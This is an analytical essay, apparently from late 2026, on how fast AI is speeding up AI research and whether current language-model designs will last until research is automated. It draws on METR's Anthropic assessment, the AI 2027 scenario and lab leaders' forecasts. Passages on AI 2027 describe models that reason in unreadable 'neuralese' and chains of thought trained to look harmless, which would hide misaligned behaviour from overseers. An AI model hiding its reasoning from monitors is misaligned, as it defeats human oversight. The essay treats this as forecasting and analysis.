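If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't speed up the other half, Amdahl's law implies that research can at most double in speed, even if coding becomes instant. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) asked whether this limit is consistent with eight times as much code.

Suppose research needs code and other work, such as thinking and interpreting results, in fixed proportions, and researchers spend half their time coding. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, so either extra code is useful without a matching increase in other work, or much of it contributes little to research.

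Kwa mostly takes the former view and starts from a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa puts at half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. If the share were only 30%, the same formula would give 1.87.

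The formula also assumes a value for *σ*, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work. Kwa varied *σ* and worked out what else would have to be true for code to have risen eightfold.

| *σ* (higher means code substitutes more easily for other work) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
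| 1 (the formula above) | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should have moved most of their time to that other work, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in the time left. If it is a good substitute, they should be coding nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to *σ* when code has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

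AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than on high-stakes code. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the gain per researcher to about 2. The gain would be smaller still if researchers wrote a lot of code that they barely needed, or coded more because it had become fun. However, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original gain of 2.83 per researcher would rise to 3.22.

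If a laboratory's researchers work 2.83 times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, the laboratory would progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take researchers who work about 3.5 times as fast. So an eightfold rise in code could mean less than a doubling of research speed. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

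### What employees believe

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that if this were literally true, AI would be as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered this very unlikely, and Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express reported that by October, employees using the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times in informal Slack polls.

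There is good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. In February 2026, METR thought it likely that newer tools did speed developers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

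Even an accurate estimate of speed can mislead, because people with AI tools take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Their speed can therefore rise much more than the value of their work, so METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of AI use.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's May 2026 review found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

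METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR would probably have rejected it based on the report's evidence alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* relied on much more than surveys. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, they had access to the benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

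METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence for this comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

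Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 or 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa calculated almost the same number from lines of code, but for an earlier period and with several guesses, so the close match is probably partly luck.

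METR gave the Slack polls very little weight, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Its researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as thezvi notes, so they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

Still, the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may be slower on research problems whose answers can't be judged right away. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. METR saw nothing in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

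Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say how much they depended on the removed material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

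That is a plausible reason, but the public then has to trust METR on many points, and METR's own team did not fully agree on how to read the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. The cuts also make the continuity claim harder to test, since Anthropic could have removed evidence of a change in how the new models are built.

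### Which thresholds have AI systems reached?

According to Fortune, AI systems have reached the level of a research intern by OpenAI's "own metrics". Anthropic's evidence supports a similar judgement of Claude, at least for work with a clear goal. The company reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

Neither company claims to have an automated researcher. OpenAI hopes to build one by March 2028, and its agents still often need help with tasks that would take a person less than a day. The nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training came closer because they designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

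Full automation is further off by the replacement test, since people at both companies still decide what to work on. It is less clear whether the speed test in Anthropic's policy has been met. In August 2026 the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's best estimate for October is almost exactly a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

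## What have forecasters and laboratory leaders predicted?

Most people who forecast automated AI research give a date but say little about how the system will work. The most detailed exception is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a language model begins to automate research and its successors then change a great deal. By the time they outperform every human researcher, they still fit the loose continuity claim but no longer fit the strict one. The heads of the AI companies have mostly described what their systems will do, and several have left the design open.

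### Forecasts from 2016 to 2024

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that people would build human-level AI with known learning methods and far more computing power, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put the chance of it at more than 10%. He argued that safety researchers should prepare for it, partly because they could already study systems of that kind. He expected a superhuman version to come from reinforcement learning. His forecast was about how few new ideas AI would need, so an agent trained entirely in simulated games would have fulfilled it.

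Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described AI development as a collection of tasks that companies could hand over, one at a time, to specialised AI services. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system that pursued its own goals or rewrote itself. Drexler looks right so far about the gradual handover but mostly wrong about the specialisation, since one general model can now write the code, run the experiment and draft the paper.

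In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how fast developers were gaining computing power, made five guesses at how much a human-level system would need, some of them based on the human brain, and calculated when developers would have enough. The answer centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with getting the drivers of progress right. Improvement since 2020 did come largely from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, and no "totally different incommensurable paradigm" took over. But the date now looks about twenty years too late. A forecast that is wrong about timing need not be wrong about the kind of system, or vice versa.

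Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to stating the continuity claim outright in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, then added "unhobbling", his term for giving models better chains of thought, tools and the ability to work on long projects. He thought such models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund based on this view of AI, so he gains if it proves right.

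### AI 2027, stage by stage

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which trains each of its models mainly to help build the next one. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote much of the final text.

| Date in the scenario | System | What is new about it | What it can do in research | Speed of algorithmic progress |
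|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | More training on coding, web browsing and AI research | Solves well-specified coding problems, but is bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost continuous reinforcement learning, with new weights every day | Nearly matches the best human research engineers, with the research taste of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile | 3× |
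| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Latent reasoning, long-term memory stored as vectors, and a better way of learning from hard problems | Codes better than any human | 4×, rising to 10× by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | New learning algorithms that need less data and computing power | Does AI research better than any human, even as a single copy | about 50× |

A speed of 1.5× means a week of work with AI brings as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. This figure excludes further progress from growth in computing power.

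Agent-2 is the first departure from today's design. Every day, OpenBrain updates the model's weights with new training data produced by the current version. A model's work on Monday can therefore change the weights it uses on Tuesday, so the fixed-weights part of the continuity claim would probably be false for all but very short projects. This still differs considerably from how an employee learns, because every copy of Agent-2 gets the same new weights.

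Agent-3 departs further from a standard transformer, in which information from the last layers can get back to the first layers only through the token the model has just written. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Agent-3 instead feeds back the vector inside the network, a list of thousands of numbers that might carry over 1,000 times as much information. It can reason for a long time without writing anything down, so people can no longer read its reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this neuralese.

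They also explain why they expected it in 2027, not earlier. When a standard transformer trains on existing text, it can predict every token at once because all the earlier tokens are already there. With feedback, each prediction has to wait for the vector from the previous one, which leaves expensive chips partly idle. In April 2025 the gain didn't seem to justify the lost efficiency, and as far as the team knew, no leading company had used the idea in its best models. They expected better techniques to change that by April 2027. They also expected pretraining, where losing parallel processing matters most, to make up a smaller share of training.

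The other advance in Agent-3 is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain gives a model extra time, tools or parallel copies, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to reach answers of that quality directly. Then it repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used a similar loop to train AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Using this loop on a language model would count as an ordinary improvement, and all five parts of the continuity claim would still be true.

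In the scenario, continual training arrives two months before the superhuman coder, latent reasoning in the same system as the coder, and the new learning algorithms with the superhuman researcher. Agent-3 does not replace OpenBrain's scientists, and in June 2027 research would still slow by half without them. By the time the company could do without them, its system would no longer write out its reasoning or have fixed weights. That system would still have begun with pretraining on text, since Agent-3 and Agent-4 share their pretraining.

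In the scenario, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain find the methods behind Agent-3. These automated researchers do in months the years of work that a new design needs before it can compete with the present one. A short timeline may therefore favour the present design less than it seems to.

Kokotajlo and colleagues treated neuralese as uncertain. They suggested that models might instead learn to reason in an artificial language, or that companies might train chains of thought to look harmless until they stopped being informative. They also said the first systems to automate AI research might "still be thinking in mostly-faithful English chains of thought". In that case, they wrote, misaligned behaviour would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more hopeful.

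In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledged that each vivid detail in the scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, and that critics can seize on these details. The host, Daniel Filan, took the realistic parts to be the rough date and the shape of the trajectory. The arrival of neuralese in March 2027 is best read as one of the details. The more robust prediction is that the design will change in some important way while AI is taking over the research.

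### How the dates have moved since

Even when *AI 2027* was published, most of its team expected a later date than 2027. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that the others had later dates. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

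The predicted dates then moved later, and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, the medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's time horizons had been growing faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered, from three years to one, his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

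In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's three main guesses: AI currently doubles coding speed, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 (2 − 1) to 19 (20 − 1), which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

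and leads to the spring of 2028. The result depends a good deal on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied one of about 3.6 months, which would cut the wait to 15 months, but Kokotajlo used a longer figure partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's scenario against events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70–90%. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

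These grades cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the usefulness of agents. The scenario's main predictions about AI design can't be graded until 2027, so its good record so far is no evidence that latent reasoning or daily weight updates will arrive on schedule.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. If METR was right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before the revision, the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member of the team now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had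 previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They reached this view in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line pointed to July or September 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. Their forecasting model generates thousands of possible futures, and they also looked at only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. That date moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

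The spread is wide, and much of the change rests on METR's single, quite uncertain estimate for one company. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* drew the opposite lesson that same month from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI, where the tasks are messier than those in benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released the same detail. The two findings are therefore about different companies and quantities, and both could be right if models are improving quickly on tasks with clear answers while day-to-day research is slower to benefit.

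None of this changed the forecast of what kind of system it will be. The team defines its milestones by which people a system could replace, so a network of any design could qualify. Lifland and colleagues extended trends from language models, but those trends already span one big change, from relying mainly on pretraining to heavy use of reinforcement learning. Another change could happen without visibly breaking the trend.

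### What the laboratory leaders expect

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme. The company has since announced the intern-level assistant on time. Altman's wording does not specify what kind of AI system either would be.

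In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the 2028 researcher as a system of many agents that could tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology and economics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He expected it to amount to "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals. He planned to get there by continuing to improve the problem-solving of tools like Codex. This is in outline the continuity claim that progress will come from a better model in a larger scaffold, though Pachocki did not rule out changes inside the model. At the time he trusted AI to run experiments that would once have taken him a week of coding, but not to design a complex system by itself.

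By September Pachocki was more worried than confident. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect the current pace of progress to end in recursive self-improvement, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026). He also called for voluntary slowdowns. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) summarizes the essay and gives the timeline as "a few years". Mowshowitz adds that the essay followed a leak about architectural changes, and that Pachocki was hurrying to correct misunderstandings that might lead companies to stop caring whether they could monitor their models. Evidently a laboratory can change its designs without changing its public milestones.

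A company that sells language models has a financial interest in predicting that they will be enough to automate AI research, since its investors are betting on it. Pachocki's warnings are harder to explain this way, because he was arguing for limits on his own employer. But his essay suggests another reason for caution about such forecasts. He argued that people can steer progress in AI and have so far steered it largely towards recursive self-improvement. When those who allocate the computing power predict that the next system will be built from the present one, they are partly announcing a decision. That makes the forecast more likely to come true at their own company, but weaker evidence about whether some other approach would have worked sooner.

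In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described powerful AI as probably similar to today's language models, but allowed that it might have a different architecture, involve several models working together or be trained differently. These exceptions leave little of the strict claim that powerful AI will be built the same way as today's models. The essay's argument doesn't depend on the design, because it is about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and peace.

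Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said in interviews that artificial general intelligence may need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, and he has named continual learning and long-term planning among the gaps. He also wants to scale current systems as far as possible, because he expects them to be at least a key part of the final system. DeepMind made its name with game-playing systems that learn by trial and error, so a need for new breakthroughs would suit it. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the mental abilities of a person, which is a higher bar than automating AI research. A language model could in principle automate AI research first and then help find the missing breakthroughs.

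Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the prediction that would be easiest to prove wrong. In May 2026, he wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. These figures imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027 (30 of the remaining 70 points).

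He argues that AI research consists mostly of hard, unglamorous work. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare, so AI could drive most progress without having any. Much of his evidence concerns how well AI agents do this kind of work. Their scores for reproducing the results of published papers rose from about 21.5% on one benchmark's hardest tasks in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. They did less well at fine-tuning small language models, a job closer to what the laboratories do. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' developers.

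Clark kept his figure for 2027 low because he thinks research also needs some creativity, and he saw few signs of it in AI systems. He noted that ten years after AlphaGo surprised Go players with Move 37, no comparably impressive insight had replaced it as the standard example. He made this point in May, before most of the year's AI proofs of famous conjectures, so he might put it differently now.

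Clark thinks that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, the failure will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent something new. Hardly anyone else ties the date to the design in this way. But a missed date wouldn't necessarily mean the design was deficient, because automation could also come late if chips ran short or companies held back. OpenAI had already slowed the training of some of its most advanced systems by August 2026, according to Exame. Success by 2028 wouldn't settle the strict claim either, since a model that reasoned in hidden states could also train its successor.

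### Surveys, and how past forecasts have turned out

Researchers outside the leading companies have been more doubtful. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is one of the few surveys that cover the approach, and on its face it is strong evidence against continuity with current systems.

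The question was about general intelligence, though, and a system could automate AI research without being able to do everything people can. "Scaling up current approaches" is also vague. Someone who answered "unlikely" in 2025 might have meant that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough, which most developers would have accepted by then, or that language models would never lead to general intelligence. Academics who study other approaches also have a stake in the answer, just as company leaders do.

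Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Anyone who had assumed that the company heads' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months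 to come true would have done well.

Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He gave two main reasons for such errors. He had placed his estimates halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the usual curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

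This is a reason to take the company leaders' dates more seriously than many people did in 2025, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about design. Nearly all the forecasts that Todd scored were about benchmarks, revenue, time horizons or how much people use AI, and someone could forecast those well without knowing anything about what is inside the models. The researchers who expected so little of AI in mathematics misjudged how fast it would improve, but they could still be right that it lacks something.

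One of Todd's predictions does bear on design. In March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and agent scaffolding. All four were still working in October 2026. That is close to a successful forecast of the loose continuity claim for the first 18 months or so, and he made it when many people expected pretraining to stop producing gains. It leaves the strict claim open, because a laboratory that moved its model's reasoning from text into hidden states would still be using more computing time for each answer.

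## Why expect the present design to last until research is automated?

The four sources of progress that Todd listed in March 2025 kept working for the next 18 months. For the continuity claim to hold, scaffolded language models must also stay ahead of every rival until AI systems can do AI research without people. The simplest reason to expect this is that AI systems may reach that point soon.

### How soon could agents do a month's work, or a year's?

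Many estimates of the remaining time start from METR's time horizons. To measure one, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then puts a model in a scaffold and has it try each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve, which has roughly this form:

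chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. If the trend continues, the time until agents reach those lengths is

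- working month: 3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 3.6 × 2.6 ≈ 9.5 months
- working year: 3.6 × log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 3.6 × 6.2 ≈ 22 months

That would be September 2027 for the month and autumn 2028 for the year. A rival design would have to go from an idea to a frontier system before then.

The dates depend on the doubling time. Using an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. Agents would reach a working year in mid-2030 at the slower rate and in the spring of 2028 at the faster one.

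*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that earlier data, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

Growth could also speed up. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because an agent that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One reader objected that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project that lasts years.

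### Why a long time horizon isn't the same as research

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and software scores the results. The people METR times are also new to the task, so a 27-hour horizon compares an agent with a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the project for a year. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. None of the tasks involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. A researcher at an AI company shares scarce chips with colleagues and can lose weeks to a badly designed experiment.

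The measurements are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In METR's January 2026 set, people had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff guessed that agents' horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 on tasks like those in the old set. That is almost four times the figure METR published in November for a harder set, so the horizon depends a good deal on which tasks are included.

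A 50% success rate is also low for work that nobody checks. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on one-hour tasks.

Data on real research tasks give much shorter horizons. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the time horizon for OpenAI's own work at a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. Naam calculated that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer.

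Part of this gap comes from how people count hours. An expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times, so an hour of work at OpenAI may correspond to several hours in METR's tests.

If growth stays fast, gaps of this size also matter less than they appear to. At METR's doubling time, a tenfold gap closes in a year. Starting from two hours instead of 27 would move the date for tasks that take a working year from the autumn of 2028 to the autumn of 2029. OpenAI's agents have improved quickly. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. But Naam's measure, which requires 80% success, has grown much more slowly.

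Some of what researchers do may not get easier for agents as their horizons lengthen, which is a harder problem for the extrapolation. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). If good judgement improves more slowly than horizons lengthen, METR's trend could continue for years before AI systems automate research, which would give a rival design plenty of time to replace the present one.

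### AI research suits the way developers train language models

Even if automating AI research takes longer than the trend suggests, language models may be unusually well placed to do it. An AI doing chemistry has to wait for reactions to finish, but AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it produces a numerical score. Reinforcement learning needs tasks like these. For example, a developer could use Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code and reward the model for the time it saved. Thousands of copies could attempt the task at once. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that progress has been especially strong where answers are easy to verify.

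A developer could in principle reward any network in this way, but one that starts from random weights would almost never write a working program, so there would be nothing to reward. A model pretrained on text and code succeeds some of the time from the start, and training can build on those successes.

Some of the most important decisions in research are the hardest to score. If it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was any good, each team gets two scores a year from such choices, while reinforcement learning typically uses many thousands. Developers can train models on smaller decisions, such as which of ten experiments to run next, and hope that the skill carries over. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the useless test designs suggest that they still need to improve further.

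OpenAI's figures complicate the argument a little, because they show that a task can be easy to check and still hard to automate. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They did worst at writing this code even though software can test it fairly directly, perhaps because it has to fit into a large system that the agent doesn't know well.

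### Money, chips and software fit the transformer

A better design can lose to a worse one that suits the available machines. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. The transformer suits AI chips because it can train on all the tokens of a text at once, and most of its computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, which those chips do best. Engineers have since spent years writing software that speeds up attention, spreads one model over thousands of chips and serves it to millions of users.

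A new design starts without any of this, so early tests may understate how fast it could eventually be. Developers also have to test it at several sizes, because many ideas that help small networks don't help large ones. Each of the larger tests uses chips that could otherwise go toward improving a product that already earns money.

Linear attention is an example of how long a new design can take to be adopted. Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation for long texts, so linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. Researchers proposed it for transformers in 2020, but it took until January 2025 for the Chinese company MiniMax to release a very large model, with 456 billion weights, that used it in most layers. In October 2025 MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said that linear attention had done worse at complicated reasoning in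 larger models, and that its software was less mature.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread much faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and about a year later Bengio and colleagues wrote that all major general-purpose models used the technique. It worked with the chips and base models companies already had, so they had little to rebuild.

The lock-in is therefore strong only against designs that need different machinery, and several rivals don't. A looped transformer, for example, reuses its layers but does the same kind of arithmetic. A large enough advantage can also overcome a well-established design. The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, within about three years of its invention, although far less money was at stake then.

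AI agents also make it easier to switch designs, because much of what makes the transformer hard to replace is software, which agents can help write. In Anthropic's code-speed test, Claude already does the kind of work that a new design would need most. Researchers now depend heavily on such agents. By October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This dependence gives companies a reason to keep improving language models, but the agents also provide a large supply of engineering labor to anyone who wants to build a replacement. Chips are harder to replace, since designing and manufacturing a new kind takes years.

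### Language models tend to absorb new inventions

Many inventions that might have produced a rival design have become part of language models. Reinforcement learning had its best-known successes in game-playing systems, and it could have led to a research agent built without training on text. Companies applied it to pretrained language models instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. He bases this on figures that OpenAI published on the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text they haven't seen. The base models improved very little on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

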